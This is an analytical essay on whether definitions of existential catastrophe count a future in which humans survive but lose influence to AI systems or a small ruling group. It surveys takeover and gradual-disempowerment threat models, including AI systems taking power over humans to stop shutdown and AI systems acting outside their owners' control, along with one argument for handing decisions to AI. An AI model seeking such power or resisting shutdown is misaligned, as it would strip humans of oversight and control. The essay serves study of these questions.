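# How definitions of existential catastrophe classify a future in which humans survive without influence

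## The definitions and six test cases

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently ruins humanity's future. The idea goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Existential Risks* (2002) identified a class of dangers that threaten all of humankind for all time to come. Human extinction is the clearest example. But people who worry about advanced artificial intelligence also describe a future in which humans live on, perhaps in comfort, while AI systems (or a few people who control them) make all the important decisions. This is usually called disempowerment, or loss of influence, and it means that humans can no longer significantly affect the course of the future.

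According to *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a catastrophe would cause extinction only if it eliminated virtually everyone across the wide range of environments humans inhabit and left any survivors unable to sustain themselves. This condition is demanding but clear. Survival without influence has no similarly clear criterion. Some definitions of existential catastrophe include it, others exclude it, and several are unclear until their key terms are defined.

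Everyday usage doesn't make clear whether a future in which humans are safe and well fed but powerless counts as an existential catastrophe. *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI* (2024) predicts the "permanent disempowerment of humanity, e.g. human extinction" by 2100, which makes extinction one example of disempowerment. Fenwick (2025), in *Gradual disempowerment*, an article for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, is more guarded, saying that the sidelining of human interests and the loss of human control would "potentially" constitute an existential catastrophe. The online forum LessWrong describes existential risks as having astronomically large negative consequences, and gives extinction and permanent global totalitarianism as examples.

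### Risk and catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is an event, and an existential risk is the chance that such an event happens. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) gives the example of an asteroid that wipes out intelligent life on Earth, which would be an existential catastrophe.

The best-known definitions are of existential risk rather than existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves points out that Bostrom, strictly speaking, never defines the catastrophe in his most-cited wording. He says what an existential risk threatens, and Greaves takes that to be the catastrophe. This seems a fair reading, and it also works for Bostrom's 2002 wording.

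A risk can also be real when the catastrophe was never possible. Before the first atomic bomb test, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because people at the time did not know enough to rule the disaster out. He later made the same point in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), where he wrote that an empty cave is unsafe to enter if you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there.

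Whether an outcome would be an existential catastrophe is a separate question from how likely it is, and people can disagree about one while agreeing about the other. For example, someone might think it nearly certain that AI systems will end up in charge but deny that this would be an existential catastrophe. Bales draws a similar distinction in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, where he treats the meaning of "human disempowerment" as something to settle before estimating the odds of a takeover. Probability does affect the classification when humans have lost their influence but might regain it, because the chance of recovery is part of the description of the outcome.

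### Extinction and existential catastrophe

The simplest definition equates existential catastrophe with extinction. In the version that Cotton-Barratt and Ord examine, an existential catastrophe is "an event which causes the end of existence of our descendants", so no outcome in which our descendants survive counts. They consider this a natural boundary that anyone can understand, and they recommend using the term "extinction risk" wherever it is adequate.

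Cotton-Barratt and Ord object to the extinction-only definition with an imagined case. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, with no chance of escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming fails for decades and everyone dies. Under the extinction-only definition, the eruption is the existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think that most of the damage came much earlier, when the regime became impossible to remove, and they want a term for that moment.

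Greaves argues that defining existential catastrophe as the extinction of the human species covers too much. It would include an extinction at the end of the universe's habitable life, which nobody could have prevented and which is not a catastrophe in any sense that matters for decisions. It would also include the slow evolution of *Homo sapiens* into something else. She therefore revises the definition to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. This still leaves out outcomes that worry people who study these risks. Her examples include a nuclear war after which the survivors live at subsistence level and advanced civilization never returns, and climate change that permanently and massively reduces the number of people the Earth can support.

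The reason for grouping such outcomes with extinction, even though billions of people go on living in some of them, is that extinction destroys humanity's future as well as the people alive at the time. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the second ends all later history. Bostrom estimates that if a billion people can live sustainably on Earth for another billion years, and a life lasts about a century, there is room for roughly 10<sup>16</sup> lives on this planet alone. If the main loss in extinction is the loss of that future, an event that killed nobody could in principle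 be nearly as great a loss.

Bostrom's 2002 paper also draws a comparison with single lives. He calls a risk "terminal" if it would either annihilate its targets or cripple them irreversibly, so that they lose most of their potential to live the sort of life they aspire to. For one person, death is terminal, but so are permanent severe brain injury and a lifetime prison sentence. Permanent enslavement is terminal for a whole people. An existential risk is a terminal risk whose target is all of humankind. Bostrom classes a Nazi-style Reich that lasted only a decade as an endurable risk because, although it would be horrible, humanity could eventually recover.

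The EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe* counts a collapse of civilization as existential only if it is both global and irreversible. A global collapse from which people recover is a global catastrophe, a lesser category, no matter how many people it kills.

Calling an outcome an existential catastrophe is also not a moral judgement. Bostrom counts every premature extinction of humanity as an existential catastrophe, even though some theories of value would find certain extinctions relatively benign, and he states that the definition does not require an outcome to be bad, all things considered. Withholding the label does not endorse an outcome either. In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) calls new dark ages for humanity terrible but excludes them from his definition.

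### The wider definitions

Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating ...". In the second case, intelligent life survives but permanently loses most of its potential, which loosely means what the future could still hold. How to measure potential exactly is disputed. "Earth-originating intelligent life" is broader than *Homo sapiens* and might include AI systems.

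In 2013 Bostrom reworded his definition so that an existential risk threatens either the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or, if that life survives, the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". The words "premature" and "desirable" were added. Bostrom would count it as a success, not a premature extinction, if humanity died out at the physical limits of the universe after realising a reasonably large part of its potential. The word "desirable" means that nobody can apply the second half of the definition without some view about which developments are good. Both papers also sort existential risks into four categories, but the categories differ.

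Ord gives the shortest definition of an existential catastrophe, "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* quotes from his book. This definition covers extinction without naming it, since an extinct humanity has no potential left. It doesn't include the word "permanent", but Ord uses the word when he describes his topic, and Greaves reads him as requiring permanence. She considers his definition essentially equivalent to Bostrom's from 2013, and adds that Ord, too, uses "humanity" as shorthand for something broader than the species.

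Five years before Ord's book, Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed a different kind of definition, in which an existential catastrophe is "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of ...". "Value" means whatever we care about and want in the world. Expected value is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by their probability, so an event qualifies if it makes the future worth far less on average. They wanted the definition to cover partial losses, because a civilization's potential comes in degrees. They don't specify how large a "large fraction" must be.

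Cotton-Barratt and Ord remark that the definitions they compare usually agree on whether something is an existential risk. They recommend the expected-value version for more unusual scenarios, and survival without influence is surely one of those. None of the five wordings mentions influence, control or power, so a loss of influence can qualify only if it means that our descendants cease to exist, potential shrinks or expected value falls. Whether any of these happens depends on details that the word "disempowerment" doesn't specify, such as who is in charge, whether the new rulers are conscious, how the humans live and whether they could ever regain their influence.

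### Six test cases

The six cases below specify those details differently. Humans survive in all of them, and their loss of influence is permanent in all but case 5.

1. *Comfortable reserve.* AI systems without experiences, and indifferent to human values, hold all power, while billions of humans live well on Earth.
2. *Valuable successors.* The humans live as in case 1, but the AI civilization is conscious and flourishing.
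3. *Miserable subjects.* Humans live badly under permanent rule.
4. *Small ruling group.* A few people direct the AI, and everyone else has no say.
5. *Slim chance of recovery.* Case 1, with a 2% chance that humans regain influence.
6. *Gradual loss.* The end state of case 1, reached in many small steps without a takeover.

Case 1 is the reference point. It resembles a scenario of Bostrom's in which machines without consciousness replace biological intelligence, so that the future is wealthy and capable but contains no conscious beings. In case 1, however, humans survive on one planet and live rather well. The case also assumes that the AI systems create no other beings whose lives go well. Greaves notes, crediting a discussion with Bales, that AI systems without sentience could create large numbers of such beings. Without this assumption, case 1 would be closer to case 2, where humans have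 the same lives and the same lack of power, and only the inner life of the AI civilization is different.

In case 3, life is bad for humans and the rule over them never ends. The rulers may be AI systems or people. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord described a future of this kind as "a world in chains", in which a totalitarian regime has gained global power and keeps people in extremely constrained lives.

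In case 4, unlike the first two, some humans still steer the future, but very few. The case does not specify how the excluded majority live or what the few want to do with their power, and both could vary enormously. This makes it less tidy than a comparison between cases 1 and 2, where a change of classification can have only one source. It still belongs here because "humanity" has kept its influence in one sense and lost it in another.

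Case 5 adapts two examples from the literature. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine a totalitarian regime from which there is "only a slight chance that humanity will ever escape", and Greaves describes a "dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", where the chance of overthrow is around 1%. Both examples involve oppression, but case 5 keeps the comfortable lives of case 1 so that the two cases differ only in the 2% chance.

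Case 6 has the same outcome but reaches it gradually. Fenwick describes how people might have incentives to hand over more and more control to AI systems, across the economy, politics and culture, until human interests no longer count for much. This could happen even if efforts to stop AI systems from seeking power or scheming succeed. It involves no coup, and there may be no date on which humans lost their influence. Yet the extinction-only definition and the expected-value definition both contain the phrase "an event", so anyone applying either one to case 6 has to say which event that would be, or treat the whole slow handover as one.

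## Describing what humans have lost and who now holds control

The word "disempowerment" covers losing the vote, having to obey a captor and no longer being able to get enough food, which are quite different losses. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which examines the argument that AI systems will tend to seize power, points out that few versions of that argument discuss power at any length. It reads Bales as saying that many senses of disempowerment could fall well short of existential catastrophe. Two people can therefore agree that humans would be disempowered and still picture very different outcomes.

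Before choosing a definition, it helps to write down five facts:

- which powers humans have lost
- who or what has gained them
- how the surviving humans live
- what the new holders of control do with the future
- how likely humans are to get their powers back

The word "disempowered" describes, at best, part of what humans have lost, and it doesn't establish whether the loss is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores the two separately. One score describes human influence at a given time, from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). The other is low when the estimated probability of permanent loss is high. People who had handed nearly everything to AI systems but could still take it back would score low on the first and high on the second.

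### Power over people and power to do things

Bales begins with two notions of power from political philosophy. One person has "power over" another if they can get that person to do things they otherwise wouldn't. "Power to" is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and Bales focuses on the capacity to build a flourishing life.

Power over someone doesn't always disempower them. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays in which position. The players consent to this, and the coach uses the power to improve their skills and careers, so it would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them. Bales reserves "domination" for illegitimate power over others. On one influential view, the mere ability to control people is enough for domination. By that standard, the AI systems in case 1 probably dominate the humans on their comfortable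 reserve, even if they never interfere with them.

Bales's second kind of disempowerment is incapacitation, in which people lose the power to get food and shelter, form social connections and build meaningful lives. The third is disenfranchisement, in which humanity as a whole loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilization, and AI systems play the key role in how society develops.

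The humans in case 1 are disenfranchised without being incapacitated, since they have no say in the future but still live well. Bales's definition of disenfranchisement excludes every process in which humans play a central role, including the whims of a single human dictator. In case 4, if a few people direct the AI, humanity has therefore not been disenfranchised in his sense, although nearly every individual human has lost their say. Bales mentions such a seizure of power as a way of disempowering all other humans, but he sets it aside to concentrate on AI takeover.

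### When a gain for AI is a loss for humans

If AI systems gain a great deal of power, humans don't necessarily lose a great deal. Bales considers a simple argument that they must, because power has a "dual nature" and whenever one party gains it another loses it. This is true of domination, which requires someone to dominate, but not of "power to", the ability to do things. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer may become rich and be able to do much more, but the patients can do more as well.

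The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that things like money and technology help with almost any goal. This supports only the claim that they will seek "power to", meaning the ability to achieve their goals. The simple argument therefore fails, because it uses "power" in one sense for what AI systems will gain and in another for what humans must lose.

A better argument has to explain how the gain would cause the loss, and Bales offers two explanations. AI systems might take power over humans to use our labour, or to stop us from shutting them down or building a rival. The systems would have to be capable enough to control us, but not so superior that they had little use for our work and little to fear from us. Bales calls this range a Goldilocks zone. It may not exist, if any system able to control humans is already too capable to need them.

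The argument is also simplest if force works better than trade. Bales compares AI systems to nations, which sometimes go to war for what another country produces and sometimes buy it. War is risky even for the stronger side, and humans under attack would presumably fight back with whatever AI systems they still controlled.

The other way is that AI systems might acquire resources that humans need, without any struggle for control over people. Theft or competition for a limited stock would leave humans with less, though other ways of acquiring resources, such as a new mining technology, could leave everyone with more. How much humans would lose depends on the systems' goals. Bales contrasts a stock-trading system whose goal is to give advice on one trade within the next minute with a system whose goal is to make money, where more is always better and there are no limits on when or how. The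 second could always use more resources. If systems of this kind were powerful enough, they might take what humans need to live well.

Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment is relatively strong if AI systems are vastly more capable than humans and have goals this broad. But he finds the existing arguments for those premises speculative and considers the matter unsettled.

One of Bales's examples is close to cases 1 and 2. Humans keep most of Earth's resources and run a flourishing society, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilization there. The systems might allow this because they care a little about human flourishing, or because humans have weapons so destructive that taking Earth isn't worth the risk. Bales says humanity would be largely disenfranchised because it would have no say in the broadest sweep of civilization.

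In a footnote, he concedes that some people would deny that this is disempowerment, because humans could still create a flourishing civilization. He leaves the question somewhat open, but thinks the word fits better the more undesirable the situation is. How undesirable it is depends partly on whether the AI civilization is morally desirable and on whether morality demands that vast resources go to good ends. In this example, then, nobody can confidently apply the label before considering value, because they would first need to know what the AI systems do with the galaxy.

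### Losing influence without a takeover

Case 6 involves no seizure of power. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, gives the best-known account of how this might happen. It was released in January 2025 and appeared later that year as a position paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference.

"Gradual Disempowerment" gives two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. The systems also need human labour and thought to function, so they can't neglect people too badly. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need people. If AI systems become better and cheaper than people at almost everything, economies, states and cultures will no longer need people, and deliberate steering will become weaker too.

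Firms pay people because they need human labor. When AI systems can do the work instead, people lose their wages and, with them, much of their influence over what the economy produces.

The state depends on people partly for tax revenue. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI profits has little incentive to represent its citizens. Politicians might also ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Humans would still hold office, but AI systems would do much of the governing.

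Culture is the least obvious of the three. AI systems might come to produce most of the art and entertainment people consume, and provide much of their companionship. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, which is mostly critical, praises one part of this argument. Until now, cultures have had to keep people alive and economically productive, because a society whose culture failed at this would lose out to others. Once AI systems do the work, an ideology hostile to human life could spread without putting its supporters at a competitive disadvantage.

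It may be hard to use one of these systems to protect the others, for instance by passing laws that preserve human jobs. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the money on influencing politicians and public opinion, and friendlier laws and attitudes then let them replace more workers. States might also use AI to shape what their citizens think and do, which would make it harder for people to organise against these changes. Those who resist tend to lose out to competitors who don't. All of this could happen without an AI system disobeying anyone or plotting against humanity.

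### From lost influence to existential catastrophe

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that this process could lead to an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence over crucial societal systems", and so to an existential catastrophe. Most of their argument concerns the loss of influence. They argue much more briefly that this loss would be an existential catastrophe, which requires several further premises.

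The loss of influence has to be global, since otherwise people elsewhere would still have a say in the future. It also has to be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts humans as permanently disempowered only if they have lost influence and will never have a realistic way to regain it. An AI system doing a job that a person used to do isn't enough to count as this kind of loss.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that human flourishing takes substantial resources, so people who can no longer command any might eventually be unable to feed themselves, which could lead to extinction or something similar. Their argument assumes that whoever or whatever is in control won't provide the resources anyway.

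The strength of that assumption depends on what people would need. In online discussion of the paper, one participant put the cost of feeding everyone at about 1% of the world's current economic output, which would be a trivial share of a much larger AI economy. Another replied that keeping people as comfortable as they are today would take more like 100% of current output, though output would also grow. These figures don't show whether AI systems would pay, but they suggest that keeping people alive requires a much weaker assumption than keeping them comfortable.

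The argument about resources doesn't apply to case 6, because the humans there live well. Kulveit and colleagues allow for such outcomes by distinguishing absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet basic needs, from relative disempowerment, in which people may be richer than today but have little influence. Counting relative disempowerment as an existential catastrophe requires a different reason. One reason could be that losing control is catastrophic in itself, as *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) holds when it assumes that no reward could make up for a loss of autonomy. Another could be what AI systems do with the rest of the future.

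### Objections to the gradual account

In the Marginal Revolution blog post *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen calls the argument one of the smarter ones he has seen but is far from convinced. He asks when humans were ever in control. He says an individual has always had almost no bargaining power against a society united against them, but societies hardly ever unite in this way. He sees no reason to expect AI systems to collude against humans either, and thinks lasting checks and balances are far more likely.

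The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, correctly replies that the paper doesn't depend on collusion. Its argument is about competition, and AI systems that compete fiercely with one another could still leave humans with no bargaining power. On the question of control, he says that no single group of humans was ever in charge, but that human preferences, though very unequally weighted, have still shaped events more than anything else, because systems that failed people badly enough broke down or had to change. Cowen's question is still a useful warning about the first item on the list. People never had complete control, so the loss should be measured against the influence they really had.

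Mowshowitz adds a premise he thinks the paper leaves unstated, that AI systems will increasingly act without any real control by their owners. Owners who insist on making the decisions themselves will lose to those who don't.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes this picture of ownership. Even if people stop earning wages, some will still own capital, and AI systems could invest it for them. If AI systems don't earn wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, governments could tax that income at more than 50%. People with money would also still decide which cultural products succeed. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would have strong reasons to avoid losing control, and AI advisers to warn them, provided the AI is aligned (meaning it does what its users intend).

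On this view, the likely result is extreme concentration of power among humans. The notes include a guess that outcomes in which all humans lose power despite aligned AI are ten times less likely than either such a concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. The notes are presented as very rough thoughts, so the exact ratio shouldn't carry much weight. But if the criticism is broadly correct, gradual loss leads to case 4 rather than the end state of case 1.

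According to the notes, it is also unclear whether handing decisions to AI is bad, since an aligned system might look after people's interests better than they could themselves. Because the process is slow, people would have time to understand it and respond.

In the online discussion, a defender of the paper described two competing teams of humans and AI systems. Team A asks its AI to make the team as powerful as possible by the end of the week. Team B asks for the same thing, but insists that its humans stay in charge. The defender predicted that team A would win but its humans would lose power. A critic replied that, with aligned AI, staying in charge puts team B at almost no disadvantage, because its AI can compete just as hard and still let the humans decide how to use the resources in the long run. The critic thought they disagreed about whether keeping control sets humans back once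 or disadvantages them permanently. This seems to be the central question for the gradual account, and neither side had evidence that could settle it.

A LessWrong commenter argues that complete disempowerment is unlikely as long as AI systems don't lie egregiously to their creators, AI systems don't get strong legal rights before people are confident that they are aligned, and there is no global war. One of the paper's authors mostly agreed about these conditions, and added that the paper hadn't said enough about the connection with AI takeover, which gradual disempowerment might make more likely. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a later critique, points out that gradual accounts all assume AI progress continues without interruption while humans lose influence.

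### Filling in the five facts

For three of the test cases, the five facts look like this:

| | Case 1: comfortable reserve | Case 4: small ruling group | Case 6: gradual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Powers lost** | All influence over civilization, but not the ability to live well | Most people's influence; a few people keep theirs | As in case 1, but bit by bit |
| **Who gained them** | AI systems without experiences | A few people who direct the AI | AI systems without experiences |
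| **How survivors live** | Well, on Earth | Not specified | Well, in the end state |
| **What happens to the future** | AI systems indifferent to human values shape it and create no other beings whose lives go well | Not specified | As in case 1 |
| **Chance of recovery** | None | None for the excluded majority | None in the end state, but higher earlier on |

Case 1 is complete, but it wouldn't be if it left out whether the AI systems have experiences. The remaining description, in which AI systems hold all power and billions of humans live well, would fit case 2 equally well. Anyone who thinks the lives of conscious AI systems can be part of a good future couldn't classify the outcome without knowing whether these systems are conscious.

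Case 4 doesn't specify what the ruling group does with the future or how everyone else lives. The first gap is more serious. The group might use its power to build a rich and varied civilization that lasts for billions of years, or it might use all of it to build monuments to itself. Knowing how everyone else lives would help us classify the case, especially if their lives were terrible. But if we learned only that they were comfortable, we still couldn't tell those two futures apart.

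The end state in case 6 is as easy to describe as case 1, but the stages before it are harder to classify. At one such stage, AI systems might already write most laws and run most companies while people are still well off. This might be only a worrying period if voters and owners could take back control, but if they couldn't, the permanent loss would already have happened, even though daily life might look exactly the same. Mowshowitz distinguishes this point of no return from the time when people die, and quotes a forecast of one to five years until an irrecoverable loss of control and ten to twenty until extinction. Without an estimate of the chance of recovery at each stage, nobody can say whether a society partway through case 6 has suffered an existential catastrophe or is only heading towards one.

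## Deciding whose future counts and whether human control matters in itself

Two people can agree on all five facts about an outcome and still classify it differently, because they disagree about what the definitions mean by words like "humanity", "potential" and "value". For example, they may disagree about whether AI systems can inherit humanity's future, or whether people lose something important when they stop governing themselves, even if everyone's life goes well.

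### Who counts as "humanity"

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom defines "humanity" as Earth-originating intelligent life, and specifies in a note that "intelligent" means capable of developing language, science, technology and cumulative culture. He chooses this definition because species boundaries don't match what we have reason to value. If people evolved or modified themselves until they could no longer interbreed with present-day humans, the change would not necessarily be bad and might be very desirable. He suggests that permanently ruling out such changes could itself be an existential catastrophe.

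This definition doesn't require consciousness. The AI systems in case 1 have no experiences, but they can presumably develop science and technology, so they seem to count as part of humanity in Bostrom's sense. On this reading, humanity still controls its future in case 1, although one part of it has lost control to another. Case 1 could still be a catastrophe, because Bostrom's definition also depends on what the surviving intelligent life can achieve. He writes that intelligence may be necessary for a desirable future but isn't sufficient.

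Ord includes successors for a different reason. In a passage quoted in Michael Aird's post for Convergence Analysis, Ord says he focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of that respond to moral reasons and argument. If humanity fails, he says, the capacity to push towards what is best or just will vanish from the world. He adds that if we ever "give rise to new kinds of moral agents", the word "humanity" should include them.

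According to the same passage, the value of what humanity does depends partly on its effects on non-humans. Beings outside humanity can therefore affect whether a future counts as an existential catastrophe. Aird suggests making both points explicit by defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of the long-term potential of humanity or its "descendants" to cause morally valuable outcomes.

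Aird also considers dropping humanity from the definition and referring instead to the potential for value in the universe as a whole. He rejects this because other intelligent beings might exist elsewhere, or might evolve on Earth after we die out or leave, and could create value that has nothing to do with us. Similarly, he prefers "descendants" to "Earth-originating" because a species that evolved here after our extinction would come from Earth but wouldn't be descended from us. AI systems fall in the same category under either term because people built them.

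Greaves takes an impartial view that gives humans no special weight just for being human. She thinks human extinction would be a greater loss than the extinction of other species because humans have an unusually high capacity for well-being and the intelligence to raise living standards, support huge populations and perhaps settle space. If another intelligent and sentient species replaced us as the dominant one, she argues, that need not be a catastrophe, whether we had created the species or it had evolved from a competitor.

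"Need not" is weaker than "would not", since an intelligent and sentient species could still be miserable. In a footnote, Greaves gives a more basic requirement, that large numbers of beings with high welfare exist throughout the long future. She says that a takeover by AI systems without sentience need not be an existential catastrophe, even if humanity dies out, because those systems could create such beings. Case 1 rules out this possibility by assumption.

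These authors all allow for successors, but they don't admit the same ones:

| Who belongs to "humanity" | AI systems in case 1 | AI systems in case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Only *Homo sapiens* | No | No |
| Bostrom: intelligent life that originated on Earth | Yes | Yes |
| Ord: humans and any new moral agents we give rise to | Probably not, as they are indifferent to human values | Unclear |
| Greaves: intelligent and sentient life that originated on Earth | No | Yes |

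Case 2 is "unclear" because it leaves open whether its AI systems can respond to a moral argument. An AI civilization could be conscious and happy without that ability. If these systems lack it, only the humans, who have no power, can aim at what is just, although the future still contains a great deal of happiness.

### Why cases 1 and 2 can receive opposite verdicts

The two cases look the same to people living on the reserve, and the AI systems might behave the same way whether or not they feel anything.

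If only the future of *Homo sapiens* counts, a definition must classify both cases the same way. The classification depends on what we compare them with. A comfortable life on one planet is far better than extinction but far less valuable than a human civilization spread across the galaxy.

If successors count, the two cases can be classified differently. In case 1, nobody is there to enjoy what the AI systems build, so almost all the value the future could have held is lost. In case 2, the AI systems themselves flourish. Someone who accepts Greaves's impartial standard can hold that only case 1 is an existential catastrophe, even though no human is better off in case 2.

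The verdict then depends on which artificial systems deserve moral concern. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, writes that we have very little idea how to identify them. Bostrom suggests a way to act under this kind of uncertainty. If we are unsure whether a loss of biodiversity would be bad in itself, but sure that it wouldn't be good, he thinks we have reason to prevent it. Similarly, he would count a situation as an existential risk if we reasonably judge that its outcome might be existentially bad, even if nothing about it turns out to be bad.

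A handover to AI systems that may or may not be conscious could therefore be an existential risk today. But whether the resulting world would be an existential catastrophe still depends on whether it is case 1 or case 2.

### Would AI successors have value?

Case 2 assumes that the successors flourish. Whether real AI successors would is a matter of dispute.

In his 2018 essay "When is unaligned AI morally valuable?", the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano discusses AI systems that aren't trying to do what humans want. *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* quotes his observation that many people have a strong intuition that we should be happy for our AI descendants. Christiano separates two properties these people might have in mind. An AI system could be a moral patient, meaning that it can suffer or benefit in a way that matters morally, or it could have preferences whose satisfaction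 we would regard as good.

Christiano thinks the second property matters more in the long run, because the preferences of whoever is in charge determine what else comes to exist. In the discussion of his essay, he imagined an AI system that wants certain objects to exist that happen to be conscious and have valuable experiences. He doubted that much good would come of this, because nobody would be trying to make the experiences good.

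*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, a post on the EA Forum, is more optimistic. It suggests that people expect little value from unaligned AI because they picture a "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, or because they assume it would have random or alien preferences. The post cites its author's own Twitter poll as evidence that this picture is influential. The poll is weak evidence, and even a perfect survey would only show why people hold the belief, not whether the picture is accurate.

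Carlsmith considers several reasons for optimism, including the idea that all sufficiently intelligent minds might come to share the same goals because those goals are objectively right. He rejects this idea, arguing that if you program an AI system to try to lose at chess, making it more intelligent won't lead it to see that winning is the right thing to do. It won't decide to reduce poverty either, even after it learns what people mean by "good".

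Intelligent agents might also be kind to others because cooperation benefits them. Carlsmith finds this harder to assess, but he thinks it would be unwise to depend on it when the AI systems are much more powerful than we are, and he points to the atrocities that strategic and intelligent humans have committed. He also mentions, but doesn't explore, the possibilities that AI systems would be conscious by default, feel pleasure, have their preferences satisfied or be partly aligned with human values.

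Consciousness alone wouldn't be enough. Pain seems to have evolved in animals because it helps guide behaviour. An AI system indifferent to suffering might build workers that feel pain if this was the most efficient way to make them work. A vast civilization of such workers could be much worse than case 1, where the AI systems feel nothing.

It also matters what we compare the successors with, because humans might not use the future very well either. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad doubt that AI systems should aim to satisfy human preferences, and note that some humans are sociopaths and sadists. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog goes further in a guest post for the research organisation Forethought, arguing that we should hand most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on philosophy and sometimes change their priorities in response to moral arguments.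 According to the post, this would be much better than keeping humans in control or locking in people's current values.

*The human biological advantage over AI* (2025) rejects a cruder version of this thought. Humans have created plenty for some and injustice and suffering for many, so it can seem selfish to stand in the way of a better intelligence. The paper's answer is that humans shouldn't abdicate their responsibilities. Carlsmith's chess example gives the more specific answer that a better intelligence may not have better goals. This is an objection to expecting good results from whichever systems happen to take over, but not to Bentham's Bulldog's proposal to give power only to systems that people have built to take moral arguments seriously.

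Valuable successors seem possible, and perhaps likely if people try to build them and know how. There is much less reason to expect them to arise by accident.

### Control as a means and as an end

Since none of the definitions mentions influence, losing it matters only through its effect on value or potential. The simplest account of value is welfarism, the view that an outcome's value depends only on how well the lives in it go. On this view, control matters when it makes lives better or allows more good lives to exist. A welfarist who counts the welfare of the AI systems will find little to regret in case 2.

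Welfarists still have a strong reason to want humans to keep control for now. Bostrom argues that we may be deeply confused about what is valuable, and might not even be able to imagine the best futures. If so, preserving our ability to recognise what is good and steer towards it is very valuable. Christiano similarly would strongly prefer an aligned system even to an unaligned one that would probably be a good successor, because the aligned system would keep our options open and give us time to think before doing anything irreversible.

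This argument shows that giving up control is dangerous while we are ignorant, but not that case 2 is a catastrophe, because case 2 is by definition a future in which the AI civilization flourishes. Giving up control in case 2 was perhaps reckless, even though it turned out well.

The loss of control counts against case 2 itself only if self-government is valuable apart from its effects on welfare. The definitions allow for this. Greaves says that existential catastrophes short of extinction "generally" involve a massive reduction in total welfare. She explains that she wrote "generally" because a large enough loss of some other kind of value could, in principle, also count.

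The loss of self-government would make case 2 an existential catastrophe by itself only if self-government were extremely valuable. We would need something close to the assumption in *When Autonomy Breaks* that no reward could make up for lost autonomy. Someone who regards self-government as one good among many can regret that humans have lost it and still think that most of the future's value survives in case 2.

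Carlsmith thinks that sufficiently sophisticated AI systems may have a just claim to political rights and autonomy, and Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, say that acceptable AI development must avoid both mistreating such systems and threatening humanity. If governing oneself is valuable for humans, it is presumably valuable for conscious AI systems too. In case 2 they govern themselves, and permanent human control would deprive them of that. An appeal to self-government therefore favours humans only if human self-government is special in some way.

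### The human future as a shared project

The philosopher Robert Adams gives a reason to think there is. In a 1989 passage that Bostrom quotes at length, Adams proposes to base this part of ethics on "a commitment to the future of humanity as a vast project". The project includes the hope for a more just and peaceful society, the search for knowledge, and artistic and cultural traditions in all their variety. It also includes our interest in our children and grandchildren, and the hope that they will care about their own in the same way.

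Adams thinks that continuity matters too. In his view, the way human history unfolds and its connection with the human past are of interest beyond how well people live at any one time. He says we owe this project some loyalty, and that we would owe it respect even if we came from another planet and had some understanding of it.

Bostrom concludes that Adams's view gives us a strong reason to avoid existential catastrophes, because they would end the project or drastically limit it. He uses the view to explain why such catastrophes are bad, not to decide which outcomes qualify. Deciding that is harder, because quite a lot of the project survives in case 1. People on the comfortable reserve can still write poetry, study philosophy, bring up children and try to treat one another more fairly. They have lost the part of the project that concerns the direction of civilization as a whole, and Adams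 doesn't say in the passage how large that part is.

In Case 2, the AI civilization might regard human science and art as its own history and carry them on, or it might have no interest in them. A welfarist won't care which, as long as everyone involved is equally happy either way. For Adams, the difference could determine whether the human project has continued in a new form or has shrunk to one planet.

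Adams's view also gives us a reason to care how an outcome came about. Cases 1 and 6 end in the same state, so a welfarist has to judge the two end states equally bad, but Adams can treat the cases differently. A slow transition might preserve more of the connection with the past than a sudden takeover. But people who gradually stop taking part in a shared project without noticing have hardly stayed loyal to it.

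### Do the definitions build in one set of values?

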